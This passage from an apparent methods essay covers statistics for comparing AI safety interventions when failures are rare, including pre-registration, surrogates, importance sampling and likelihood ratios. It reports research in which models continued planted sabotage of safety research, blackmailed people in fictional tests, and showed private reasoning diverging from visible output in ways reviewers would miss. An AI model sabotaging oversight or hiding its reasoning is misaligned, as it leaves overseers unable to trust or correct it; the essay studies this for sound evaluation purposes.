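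*Alpha spending* is a simpler method for comparing two versions. The company divides its 5% error allowance among a few planned checks. In the example plan, it uses 1% halfway through and 4% at the end. If the new version has no failures, stopping halfway requires a split of 8 failures to 0, with a p-value of 0.008. At the end, 6 to 0 is still enough, because its p-value of 0.031 is below 0.04. The early check doesn't raise the number of failures needed at the end in this case, because p-values for small counts change in large steps.

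An *always-valid* test lets the company check after every failure and stop whenever it likes. One such test relies on the same property of likelihood ratios as the SPRT. The company alternates trials between the two versions, and the test compares the fair coin toss behind Fisher's test with an average over every other possible split. For k failures to 0, the likelihood ratio is

2^k/(k + 1),

and the result is significant at the 5% level when the ratio reaches 20. This requires 8 to 0 instead of 6 to 0, or 11 to 1 instead of 8 to 1. If the new version never fails and the old one is expected to fail eight times, the chance of reaching the required split falls from 81% to 55%. The company can continue after a disappointing result, though, which it can't do with an ordinary test. If it knows how many trials it can afford, a plan with one or two early checks is usually the better choice.

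### A registered study of scaffolds

Pre-registration is still rare in AI research. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, note that AI venues don't require it, and Gringras calls it virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation. Before collecting data, Gringras registered the study's hypotheses, main statistical model, scoring rules and ±2-point equivalence margin on the Open Science Framework, a public research archive.

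Gringras used answer keys to score 81% of the responses. A language model judged the rest after software removed traces of the scaffold and the tested model's identity. Map-reduce, the scaffold that splits a question into parts, had the largest effect, lowering the average safety score by 7.3 percentage points (interval 6.4 to 8.1).

The registered predictions show where Gringras was wrong. Of four predictions about individual benchmarks, the results clearly supported one, that adding a critic model would reduce flattery and undue agreement. Gringras had also predicted that scaffolds wouldn't affect answers to a set of factual questions, but map-reduce lowered the score on those by 19.3 points. Without the plan, Gringras could easily have presented that drop as an effect the study was designed to find.

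Gringras lists nine differences between the study and its original plan, four of which were resolved in favour of the plan. The others include a different statistical model, an unplanned sixth language model, and a configuration error that halved the maximum length of scaffolded answers. A second registered experiment was supposed to use fresh questions but reused some from the main study, and Gringras reported it without the registered tests.

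Because these changes are public, readers can check whether they affect the results. The drop under map-reduce was 7.4 points without GPT-5.2 and 5.6 without Claude Opus 4.6, so it doesn't depend on either model. The much smaller drops under the two other scaffolds were no longer significant when either model was left out.

Gringras also excluded 2,696 of 62,808 responses, or 4.3%. Most of these came from an older Gemini model that had answered in place of the planned one. These exclusions are too few to explain the drop under map-reduce, which appears across several models. But in a comparison with 1,000 runs per version, excluding 4.3% would remove 43 runs from each version, several times the six failures in a 6 to 0 result.

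Pre-registration can't show that a test measures the right thing. Gringras discovered after early data collection that the registered questions on flattery tested factual knowledge about AI, so he replaced them in an addendum and kept the original questions as a control. The map-reduce result has a similar weakness. The scaffold usually removed the answer options when it split up a multiple-choice question, so part of the drop may reflect the change of format rather than a change in the model's safety.

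### What model reports should disclose

AI companies often publish their safety tests in a model report, a document that accompanies a new model. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for what these reports should say about tests of chemical and biological capabilities. The standard covers the quality of the reporting, not of the tests, and they expect that it could be extended to other areas.

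Several of its requirements would help a reader judge a comparison with few failures. A report should give the number of test items, the exact model version, the active safeguards and a measure of uncertainty for each result. For full credit, it must also give the number of runs. It should state whether anyone checked an automated grader against people or other graders, and either give results under other major test conditions or state that there were none.

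STREAM also asks developers to report what evidence could have changed their conclusion. For full credit, the report must state whether the developer registered this in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. In an invented example, a developer tells the British and American AI institutes beforehand that it will raise a model's risk level if the model meets at least three of five conditions. One condition is that attackers get past its safeguards in at least 40% of attempts. A developer could technically meet the requirement by admitting that it registered nothing, but readers would then know that it may have chosen the threshold after seeing the results.

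### Does registration change the results?

Most of the evidence comes from medicine. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. A trial-by-trial count of the paper's tables gives the same totals, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0005).

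Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones. Registration requires researchers to name a main outcome, which stops them from choosing the most favourable one afterwards. Of the 25 registered trials, 12 showed a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, the share of successful trials might have been about the same as before 2000.

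But other changes around 2000 could also explain the drop. Kaplan and Irvin checked whether later trials used tougher comparisons and found that the share using a placebo rose only from 60% to 64%. They thought a shortage of promising drugs was an unlikely explanation, because earlier research had supported nearly all the treatments. They couldn't rule out that better routine care had left less room for improvement, and they don't claim that registration caused the drop.

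The later trials also had outcomes that were harder to improve. About half of the earlier trials used measures such as blood pressure or artery width, compared with 4 of the later 25. This can't explain the whole change, because among trials whose main outcome was death, heart attack or a similar event, the share showing a benefit still fell from about 7 in 14 to 1 in 21.

A better test compares registered and unregistered trials of the same treatment. Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues (2016) did this with 165 trials in 32 meta-analyses in *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates*. Treatments appeared more effective in trials without prospective registration, where the odds ratios were 0.81 times those in registered trials. The interval, from 0.65 to 1.02, just includes 1, which would mean no difference.

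Other comparisons of registered and unregistered trials gave mixed results. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration* found favourable results in 31 of 35 unregistered trials (89%) and 251 of 390 registered ones (64%). *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered and unregistered trials of new cancer drugs were equally likely to favour the new drug. *Registration and reporting characteristics of trials investigating exercise therapy* reviewed trials of exercise after knee replacement and found smaller effects in those registered in advance, but those trials were also better designed in other ways. Registration probably reduces exaggeration somewhat, but the fall from 57% to 8% is too large to attribute to registration alone.

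### Secret runs, private data and outdated plans

Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro cites, doubt that registration is useful when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. A team can run the whole study in private, find a version that works and then register it as if it were new. Vaccaro replies that low costs make registration more necessary, because researchers can afford to try hundreds of variants. A team can still lie about its earlier runs, but making a false statement on record is riskier than not mentioning them.

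Fresh tasks are a stronger protection, as they are when a company picks one of many candidates. If an outsider draws them after the team has locked its plan, the team can practise in private without compromising the test. But a laboratory that holds the final tasks itself can repeat the test in secret and publish the best result. With a 2.5% chance of a false success each time, 28 repeats would give it about an even chance of getting at least one false success.

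Some plans contain details that could help an attacker. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that national AI safety institutes keep such plans in a secure registry with restricted access, and that independent experts review the methods before data collection. A laboratory could also publish a cryptographic hash of the plan, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited it. But a laboratory could deposit ten plans and later reveal only the one that fits its results, so the institute should publish the number of plans for each study.

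Because laboratories hold the data, an outsider usually can't tell whether failures have been left out of the published results. The testing software can help by numbering every run and recording it in a log that the team can't edit. If the published results skip from run 412 to run 414, the laboratory has to explain what happened to run 413. Vaccaro recommends keeping the complete inputs and outputs as well, because a provider may change a model's behaviour without changing its name. However, the log covers only runs made through that software, and no one outside the laboratory can prove that it made no others on its own computers.

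A third party that runs the test can control the tasks, the log and the scoring. However, it needs access to both versions and enough computing power for tens of thousands of runs. It also has to confirm that the model it tested is the one the laboratory releases. If it depends on the laboratory for access, it may hesitate to publish an unwelcome result.

Plans can also go out of date, especially when a model changes every few months. Vaccaro's template allows for staged plans, which state in advance what the researchers will do if a pilot gives certain results. For example, the company could agree to add trials if the two versions together have fewer than 40 failures after 9,000 trials each. Looking only at the total wouldn't reveal which version had fewer failures. If something changes that nobody foresaw, the team can file a dated amendment before it sees each version's results.

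Pre-registration doesn't help if the company replaces the model halfway through an 18,000-run test. The company can finish testing a version that customers no longer use, or start again with the new one and risk having that replaced too. Pre-registration also takes work. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams cite a survey in which researchers recommended it overall but said that it could add stress and make projects longer. The delay may be the main obstacle for a company that wants to release a model next week.

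## Can more frequent outcomes separate interventions that tie at zero?

When two interventions both pass a test without a catastrophe and a larger test costs too much, the company can measure something that happens more often. It can count a milder or earlier failure, put the agent in situations where it is more likely to fail, or estimate the small probability of a catastrophe with a statistical model. All of these can produce enough data to separate the interventions, but the data no longer describe catastrophes in ordinary use, so each approach needs its own assumption to infer which intervention prevents those catastrophes better.

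| Approach | Example for the database agent | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Count a milder failure | Attempts to delete the wrong record | The intervention doesn't make each attempt much more likely to end in permanent loss, or cause losses of a new kind |
| Make failure more likely | Start each run halfway through a careless deletion | The version that recovers better from such a start is also safer in runs that start normally |
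| Estimate the probability | Sample from a less safe version and correct for the difference | The sample includes every important kind of failure in both arms, or the fitted trend continues beyond the data in both |

### Counting milder failures

Suppose the old agent tries to delete a wrong record in 10% of its runs, and 2% of those runs end in permanent loss, so its overall rate of permanent loss is 0.2%. Detecting that an intervention halves the rate of attempts takes about 430 trials per arm, compared with about 23,500 to detect that it halves the rate of permanent loss.

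A *surrogate outcome* is a more frequent event that testers measure in place of the rare one that matters. The two are related by

catastrophe rate = (milder failure rate × share that become catastrophic) + rate of catastrophes with no milder failure.

An intervention can lower the rate of milder failures and still raise the rate of catastrophic ones. Suppose the new version groups its deletions into one long list, which a busy employee approves without reading. Wrong attempts fall by half, to 5% of runs, but 6% of those runs now end in permanent loss, because one approval covers both the records and their backups. Permanent losses therefore rise from 0.2% to 0.3% of all runs. A test with 430 runs per arm would probably miss this rise, because it would produce only about one permanent loss in each arm.

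A wider definition of failure gives more events but usually weakens their link to the catastrophe. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses three nested definitions. The strict one counts only harmful responses, the medium one adds responses that should have been refusals but weren't, and the broad one adds gibberish. An intervention could have fewer failures under the broad definition just because it makes the model more coherent, which might even make the model more useful to an attacker.

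### Heart drugs that suppressed the surrogate and raised deaths

The standard warning about surrogates comes from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). After a heart attack, patients with many irregular heartbeats are more likely to die of heart problems. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* recounts that drugs were approved because they suppressed these irregular beats. CAST then tested whether the drugs also prevented deaths by randomly assigning patients to a drug or a placebo. It randomized only patients whose irregular beats a drug had already suppressed, so the surrogate predicted success for everyone in the trial.

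The drugs encainide and flecainide raised the death rate instead. Over an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients (8.3%) on one of the two drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 (3.5%) on placebo, according to NEJM Journal Watch (1991). The difference is 4.8 percentage points, with a Newcombe interval of 2.5 to 7.3, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Non-fatal events such as fainting and repeat heart attacks were about equally common in both groups, so counting those events would not have revealed the danger either.

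CAST detected the harm because it recorded 89 deaths. A trial a tenth of the size would have had, on average, about six deaths on the drugs and three on placebo. A 6 to 3 split has a p-value of 0.51, and doctors might easily have dismissed it in favour of the much clearer data on heartbeats.

Statisticians call this reversal the *surrogate paradox*. The treatment improves the surrogate, and patients with a better surrogate tend to have better outcomes, yet the treatment makes outcomes worse. Irregular beats help to predict which patients will die, but suppressing them with a particular drug may not save anyone, because the drug can also affect the heart in other ways.

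The statistician Ross Prentice proposed that a valid surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect on the true outcome. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this a very high and probably unrealistic standard. Cancer researchers often use a more practical test, which *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* describes. They check whether the surrogate predicts the outcome in individual patients, and whether a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. Disease-free survival passed this test as a surrogate for overall survival after surgery for colon cancer, but tumour shrinkage failed it in most advanced solid cancers.

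The company would need a similar record for its own surrogate. It could take pairs of older agents that caused enough permanent losses to compare, and check whether the agent with fewer wrong attempts also caused fewer losses. But each pair is only one trial of the surrogate. Even if the two measures agreed in eight out of eight pairs, the surrogate could still be wrong about up to 31% of pairs, at 95% confidence. The next intervention might also work differently from those in all eight pairs. For instance, an approval rule changes what happens after an attempt, while a change to the prompt's wording may not.

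### Four models that tied on unprompted sabotage

AISI's earlier sabotage tests found no confirmed sabotage in any of four models, so they couldn't distinguish between the models. In April 2026 the institute published a second study, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (Kirk, Souly and colleagues), with an additional test that starts closer to failure. The study tested Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. The models again worked as research agents inside a fictional AI company, in 297 scenarios. In some of them, the research threatened the model's own continued operation.

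None of the four models sabotaged the research unprompted. A language-model judge flagged some runs, but human reviewers attributed those flags to errors by the judge. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused to help, which removes one problem with the earlier comparison. However, all four models sometimes completed only part of a task.

For the second test, the researchers had a separate model write realistic records of an agent sabotaging a project. They cut the records at various points and presented them to the tested models as the models' own earlier work. A model could then report and correct the damage or actively continue the sabotage.

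| Model | Unprompted sabotage | Actively continued sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | none found | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | none found | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | none found | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | none found | 0% |

Neither the study's abstract nor UK AISI's summary gives the number of continuation runs or a confidence interval, and both are needed to judge the ranking. If each model had 100 runs, the Newcombe interval for the gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 would be −2.5 to 11.0 percentage points. With 1,000 runs each, it would be 2.1 to 6.0. Detecting the reported gap with 80% probability would take about 460 independent runs per model, and more if several starting points come from the same record. The zero for Opus 4.7 is also uncertain, because if it came from 100 runs, the true rate could still be 3%.

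Even a precise continuation rate describes only part of the route to unprompted sabotage. A model has to start sabotaging before it can continue, so its risk is roughly

chance of starting × chance of continuing once started.

The continuation test estimates the second factor, how often a model continues sabotage once it has started, using starts that another model wrote. The first factor, how often a model starts sabotage, could differ far more between models. Suppose one model starts to sabotage once in 100,000 projects and continues 7% of the time, while another starts once in 10,000 and continues 3% of the time. The first model continues more often but completes less than a quarter as much sabotage. An unprompted test with 297 scenarios is too small to distinguish them.

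UK AISI suggests that models that continue sabotage may also be more likely to start it in situations the tests don't cover, but says that the relationship "remains unclear". The continuation rates are therefore only weak evidence about the risk that a model starts sabotage unprompted. They are more directly relevant to laboratories where several models share work, because one model could inherit a project that another has begun to sabotage.

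Opus 4.7 had the best continuation result, but it also said unusually often, without prompting, that it might be in a test. That suspicion may partly explain its zero. The models rarely noticed that the earlier work wasn't their own, so noticing this seems a less likely explanation for the differences.

Some of Mythos Preview's behavior would concern a company even if the rates were equal. When the record already contained reasoning about sabotage and the model continued it, its private reasoning and visible output disagreed in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Such cases are a small part of an already small percentage, so the 65% may rest on few runs. If the figure is accurate, human reviewers who see only the output would catch less of this model's sabotage.

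### Training on the test

A test condition that makes failure common is useful only while behavior under it still represents behavior in other situations. Training can make it unrepresentative, as Anthropic found when it tried to stop Claude from blackmailing engineers and taking other harmful actions in fictional dilemmas. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples, then averaged each version's rates of misconduct on three tests. The tests gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

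One approach trained the assistant on about 10,000 examples of resisting the temptation in scenarios much like the tests, which lowered the rate only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with almost three times as much training text.

The other approach used conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. The assistant never has to act, so these examples look much less like the tests. They produced the same improvement with 3 million tokens (word fragments), about 1/28 the size of the largest set of test-like scenarios.

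The two training methods therefore tied near zero, but the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on a broader assessment that neither set of examples resembled. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on test-like scenarios can keep misalignment from showing up in the test without removing much of it elsewhere. They note that Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. These two models also differ in other ways, so the experiments on Sonnet 4 are cleaner evidence.

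The broader assessment is also a surrogate, since it measures behaviour in tests that Anthropic designed. But it better indicates which method is safer in new situations, because neither method could improve the score by teaching the model what that particular test looks like.

The same study shows that differences between interventions are much harder to detect when failure rates are near zero. To make the advice examples, Claude drafted the user's questions, revised them, wrote answers and then rewrote the answers to fit Anthropic's written principles for its behaviour. The misconduct rate was about 1% with the full procedure, 19% without the rewriting of the answers and 2% without the revision of the questions. Kutasov and colleagues describe the difference between 1% and 2% as "within error bars". By the standard sample-size formula, detecting a difference between 1% and 19% takes about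 40 trials per arm, while detecting one between 1% and 2% takes about 2,300. The 2% result is therefore compatible both with the revision of the questions having no effect and with it halving the failure rate.

### Reweighting the failures of an unsafe model

The company may be able to estimate a rare failure's probability without waiting for it to occur in ordinary runs. *Importance sampling* draws responses from a less safe version of a model, in which failures are common, and corrects for how much less likely the real model was to give each one. For k sampled responses, the estimate is

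(1/k) × the sum, over all harmful responses, of p(x)/q(x),

where p(x) is the probability that the real model gives response x, and q(x) is the probability that the less safe version does.

Suppose the real model gives a particular harmful response once in 10,000 attempts and the less safe version gives it once in five. Each time the response appears in samples from the less safe version, it counts as 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005 of an event. In 500 of these samples it appears about 100 times, which adds up to 0.05 events, and 0.05/500 gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. Sampling 500 responses from the real model would show no event 95% of the time.

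Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied the method to five open models and 313 harmful requests. To make a less safe version of each model, they added a fixed vector to its internal activations that pushes it towards compliance. They tuned the vector's strength and mixed some of the original model back in. The method's estimates generally matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. This check excluded requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples produced no harmful response, so it provides little evidence about the method's accuracy on the rarest failures.

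Small samples can even rank two models in the wrong order. Angell and colleagues counted the requests to which each model gave at least one harmful response. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B initially failed on fewer requests than Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, but the order reversed after about 1,000 samples per request. After 10,000, Llama had failed on 74% of the requests and Qwen on 64%. This doesn't mean that Llama is more likely to respond harmfully when someone sends a request only once.

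The exact wording of a request can affect the probability of a harmful response more than the intervention does. When Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase requests without trying to make them more persuasive, that probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama's estimated probability rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. Evaluators should therefore test both interventions on the same set of wordings, since a precise estimate for one wording doesn't show which intervention is safer across the others.

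### New failures that the sampler misses

Importance sampling works only if the less safe version can give every response that the real model can. This condition is easier to meet when estimating one model's failure rate than when comparing two. A less safe version built around the baseline's failures may almost never produce the failures that an intervention introduces.

Suppose the old database agent deletes a table by mistake once in 10,000 runs, and the sampler does so once in five runs. The new version of the agent does it only once in 100,000 runs. But once in 10,000 runs, it fails in a new way, leaving a table locked while it waits for approval and corrupting the data. The sampler fails this way only once in a million runs.

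| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of mistaken deletion | 10 per 100,000 | 1 per 100,000 |
| True rate of corruption while waiting | 0 | 10 per 100,000 |
| True total | 10 per 100,000 | 11 per 100,000 |
| Usual estimate from 500 samples | about 10 per 100,000 | about 1 per 100,000 |

The new version is 10% worse, but with 500 samples the comparison makes it look 90% better about 1,999 times in 2,000. In the remaining case, the sampler produces the new failure once, and that run counts as 0.0001/0.000001, or 100 events. The estimated failure rate then jumps to 20%. Averaged over all possible samples, the estimate equals the true rate, so the method is statistically unbiased even though almost every comparison would favor the worse version.

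Mixing the real model into the sampler, as Angell and colleagues do, prevents the absurd jump in the estimate, but the sample can still miss the new failure. If half of 500 runs came from the new version itself, the chance of including that failure would still be only about 2.5%. A small spread among the weights doesn't show that the sample included it, because the weights are calculated only for sampled runs.

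The company can reduce the risk by building a sampler for each version and using both samplers on both versions. If the two samplers give very different estimates for the new version, at least one is missing some failures. Both can also miss the same failures, especially if the company made both by weakening the model's tendency to refuse. The locked table has nothing to do with refusal, so finding it takes an open-ended search of the new version's behaviour, including ordinary runs and attempts to break the approval process.

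When checking for the failure itself is slow, testers can also steer the sampler with a proxy that is quicker to check, as *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) suggests. The proxy affects only where the sampler searches, and the weights correct for that, so a poor proxy makes the estimate less precise without changing what the test measures. Steering with a proxy is therefore safer than reporting the proxy as the result, provided the search still reaches every kind of failure. The paper's demonstration used a small model of children's stories and searched for text that was unusually hard to read.

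### Extending a trend from less safe models

Logit Path Extrapolation replaces the weights with a fitted line. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, tested it on Qwen 3 4B and a version of the same model without its internal "refusal direction". A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, before turning the scores into probabilities. The method blends the two models' scores:

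blended logits = α × original model + (1 − α) × less safe model.

At α = 0 the blend is the less safe model, and at α = 1 it is the original. The procedure has four steps:

1. Start near the original model and lower α in small steps, with ten runs at each, until the blend complies with the harmful request at least half the time.
2. Work back towards the original with up to 100 runs at each step, and stop when no run complies.
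3. Plot the logarithm of the compliance rate against α and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to α = 1.

If the blend complies in 30% of runs at α = 0.5, 10% at 0.6 and 3% at 0.7, the rate falls to about a third with each 0.1 increase in α. Extending this trend to α = 1 gives a rate of about 0.1%.

Pernice and Aranguri took harmful requests that the original model had never complied with in 100 runs, and tried to predict which ones it would comply with at least once in 100,000 runs. Their method sorted the requests as well as ordinary sampling did with up to 30 times as many runs. It also beat importance sampling, though their version used the less safe model without the tuning that Angell and colleagues recommend.

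Sorting requests for one model is easier than measuring the difference between two interventions. With 100 runs at each of the three points in the example, chance could make the estimate of 0.1% too high or too low by a factor of about 15. The ratio between two such estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 40. More points and more runs would reduce these errors, but the method is much better at finding a rate's order of magnitude than at detecting that one rate is half the other.

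The straight line is also only an observed pattern, and Pernice and Aranguri say it may break in other settings. If the line bent the same way in both arms, the bend would cancel out of the comparison, but an intervention can change the bend. An intervention can also cause a new failure that becomes rarer as the blend moves towards the less safe model. For example, an agent might corrupt data because it waits too cautiously for approval. The line would then show the old failures disappearing but miss the new one.

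### Forecasting the worst inputs

A failure may be rare because only a few unusual requests cause it. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) studies a method for forecasting such failures that Jones and colleagues proposed in 2025. The method needs no actual failures, because the tester scores every request by how close the model comes to failing, for example by the probability that it reveals a password. The tester then plots the highest scores, often the top ten, against the logarithm of how rare they are, fits a straight line, and extends it to the number of requests expected in real use.

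The forecast goes wrong when the test lacks the kind of request that is worst in real use. For all eleven models that Schwarzer and Niekum tried, it underestimated the highest probability that a real user prompt marked as toxic would get a reply beginning with an offensive word. They also built a password game in which 0.32% of the prompts used optimised attacks. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of including none of these, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of including at least one. With an intervention that blocks only the ordinary attacks, the forecast would look excellent but the model would still leak the password.

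To address this, Schwarzer and Niekum train the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. In the password game, this reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold, while training that directly minimised the risk reduced it less than sixfold. Both kinds of training lowered the highest leak probability by about the same very large factor. Two interventions can therefore reduce the worst-case risk equally while their forecasts differ greatly in accuracy. If the company ranked them by forecast, it might choose the one whose risk the method underestimated more.

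Training against a risk score can also make the score less meaningful, just as training on test-like scenarios did for Claude. The score in the password game covers only the first token of a reply, so a model could lower it by leaking the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this at one model size by sampling 8,064 longer replies from each model. The original model leaked the password in 388 replies, 170 of them only after the first token. Neither trained model leaked it, which is strong evidence that both kinds of training worked but leaves the two tied at zero.

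## When is an observed reduction decisive?

A result is decisive if it would settle the choice between two interventions for people who began with different reasonable views. Someone who expected the approval rule to work will accept almost any result in its favour, so a decisive result must also convince a reasonable sceptic. The table applies several standards to four possible results for the database agent, each with 1,000 trials per version.

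| Failures, old version to new | 0 to 0 | 4 to 0 | 6 to 0 | 40 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher's p-value | 1 | 0.125 | 0.031 | 0.00002 |
| Exact 95% interval for the risk ratio | no upper limit | 0 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.85 | 0.11 to 0.51 |
| Likelihood ratio, halving over no effect | 1 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 1,700 |
| Likelihood ratio, tenfold reduction over no effect | 1 | 11 | 36 | 960 |

### A p-value under 0.05

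Both 6 to 0 and 40 to 10 pass this standard, but 6 to 0 barely passes, because one failure by the new version would raise the p-value to 0.125. If the new version's true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, a repeat of the test has a 63% chance of including at least one such failure.

A p-value also doesn't measure how large the reduction is. The approval rule takes up employees' time, so the company might want it only if it prevents at least a quarter of the deletions. To show that it does, the whole interval for the risk ratio must lie below 0.75. At 6 to 0 the interval reaches 0.85, so the result is significant but doesn't show that the rule is worth having. A result of 7 to 0 would show this, because its upper limit is 0.69.

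With 40 failures in one arm and 10 in the other, the observed risk ratio is one quarter. Both arms have failures, so the usual large-sample formula works. The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is about √(1/40 + 1/10), or 0.35. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.69, and e^0.69 is about 2, so the interval runs from half the observed ratio to twice it, or about 0.125 to 0.5. The exact interval is slightly wider. Both intervals rule out a reduction of only 25%, but whether the result proves a halving depends on the method, which is a reason to name the method in the plan if a company requires that proof.

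Even a drop from 40 failures to 10 shows only that the new version fails less often than the old one. The new version still failed in 1% of its trials, which may be far too often for release.

### Likelihood ratios and the sceptic

If the approval rule halves the failure rate, each failure has a 2 in 3 chance of coming from the old version, compared with 1 in 2 if the rule has no effect. The likelihood ratio for 6 to 0 is therefore

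(2/3)^6 / (1/2)^6 = (4/3)^6 ≈ 5.6.

For a tenfold reduction, the chance per failure is 10 in 11 and the ratio is (20/11)^6, or about 36. *Bayes Factors* (Kass and Raftery, 1995) classifies ratios of 3 to 20 as "positive" evidence, 20 to 150 as "strong" and above 150 as "very strong". So a 6 to 0 result is positive evidence for a halving and strong evidence for a tenfold reduction.

Suppose a sceptic gives the rule a 10% chance of halving the failure rate and a 90% chance of doing nothing, while a supporter reverses those probabilities. After 6 to 0, the supporter's confidence that the rule works rises to 98%, but the sceptic's rises only to 38%. They still disagree about what to do, so the result isn't decisive by the definition above. After 40 to 10, even the sceptic is 99.5% confident, so that result is decisive for these two people.

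The choice of alternative matters a great deal when failures are few. If the sceptic's alternative were a tenfold reduction instead of a halving, 6 to 0 would raise the 10% to 80%. A supporter could even compare "no effect" with "the rule prevents every failure", which gives a ratio of 64. *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014) makes the general objection that an alternative made to fit the data will always look well supported. For example, turning over the ace of diamonds is 52 times more probable if all 52 cards are aces of diamonds than if the pack is ordinary.

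The statistician Richard Royall replied that the card is strong evidence for the strange pack over the ordinary one, but not strong enough to overcome what people already believe about packs of cards. This distinction between evidence and belief doesn't help a company whose staff disagree about which alternative is plausible. They can choose the alternative before the test or average over all possible splits of the failures. Averaging gives a ratio of about 9 for 6 to 0, which is still modest evidence, and about 2,100 for 40 to 10, which is still overwhelming.

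### Replication on fresh tasks

Another 6 to 0 on new tasks would bring the total to 12 to 0. The p-value would fall to 0.0005, the likelihood ratio for a halving would rise to 32, and the upper end of the interval for the risk ratio would drop to 0.36. The first result can count towards this total only if the company didn't select it as the best of many. A 0 to 0 result gives no information about the risk ratio, however often it is repeated.

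Replication is also a check on the test itself, which the likelihood ratios above take to be sound. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a flaw, such as a judge that excuses the new version's failures, would produce a result like 40 to 10 even if the rule did nothing. The probability of the data under "no effect" then has two parts, and the likelihood ratio for a halving becomes

1 / (0.99/1,724 + 0.01) ≈ 95.

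A 1% doubt about the test reduces the ratio from about 1,700 to 95 and keeps it from rising above 100, however many trials are added. For a 6-to-0 result, the same doubt reduces the ratio only from 5.6 to 5.4. When counts are small, chance is the main problem, so the company needs more failures to compare. Once counts are large, it gains more from a replication that changes the judge, the software and the people running the test as well as the tasks.

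### The fragility index

In *The statistical significance of randomized controlled trial results is frequently fragile*, Walsh, Srinathan and colleagues (2014) defined the *fragility index* of a significant medical trial result as the smallest number of patients whose outcomes would have to change from no event to an event for the result to lose significance. To compute it, one adds events one at a time to the arm with fewer events and repeats Fisher's test until the p-value reaches 0.05. The index is 1 for a result of 6 events to 0, and 14 for 40 to 10.

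Walsh and colleagues calculated the fragility index for 399 trials in leading medical journals. The median was 8, and a quarter had an index of 3 or less. In just over half of the trials that clearly reported how many patients they had lost track of, that number was larger than the index. One trial with an index of 1 tested magnesium in 2,316 patients with suspected heart attacks and found 24% fewer deaths (p = 0.04). Three years later, a trial with more than 58,000 patients found no benefit.

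In *Fragility index is too fragile*, Gelman (2017) called the index a clever idea "built on a foundation of sand" because it depends entirely on the 0.05 threshold. Andrade (2020) considers this the index's most important limitation in *The use and limitations of the fragility index*, and adds that trials of rare events tend to be fragile anyway. *The weakness of fragility index exposed* (Condon, Sexton and colleagues, 2020) reports simulations of trials with various designs. Those with 80% power had a median index of only 4, so a low index is normal even for a well-planned trial.

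In *Dismantling the Fragility Index*, Potter (2020) objects that small trials score lower on the index for reaching the same significance with fewer events. For example, Walsh and colleagues imagine two trials of a drug. In the first, with 100 patients per arm, there are 9 heart attacks on placebo and 1 on the drug. In the second, with 4,000 per arm, there are 250 and 200. Both trials have a p-value of 0.02, but the index is 1 for the first and 9 for the second. Potter argues that if both trials are free of bias, the first doesn't deserve less trust just because it has fewer events, and recommends sensitivity analyses instead of the index.

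Another criticism is that the index can depend on very unusual patients. Alexander, Baer and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility measures for typical cases*, give an example in which only 15 of 800 participants could have reversed the result. They propose defining the index as the smallest number of trials for which more than half of all possible selections of that size could reverse the result. For 6 failures to 0, the index is 1 by either definition, because changing the outcome of any one of 1,006 of the 2,000 trials (the new version's 1,000 runs and the old version's six failures) would make the difference non-significant.

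Potter's argument is convincing as long as the counts are correct. If they may be wrong, the company can do a quick check by comparing the fragility index with the number of runs whose outcome is in doubt. If three runs of the new version crashed, the significance of the result depends on what happened in those runs when the index is 1, but not when it is 14. The likelihood ratio is still the better measure of how strong the evidence is.

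### How much evidence the stakes require

The evidence a company needs depends on what each mistake would cost. Kaur derives a threshold for deciding whether to release a model, and the same reasoning works for adopting an intervention. It needs two inputs:

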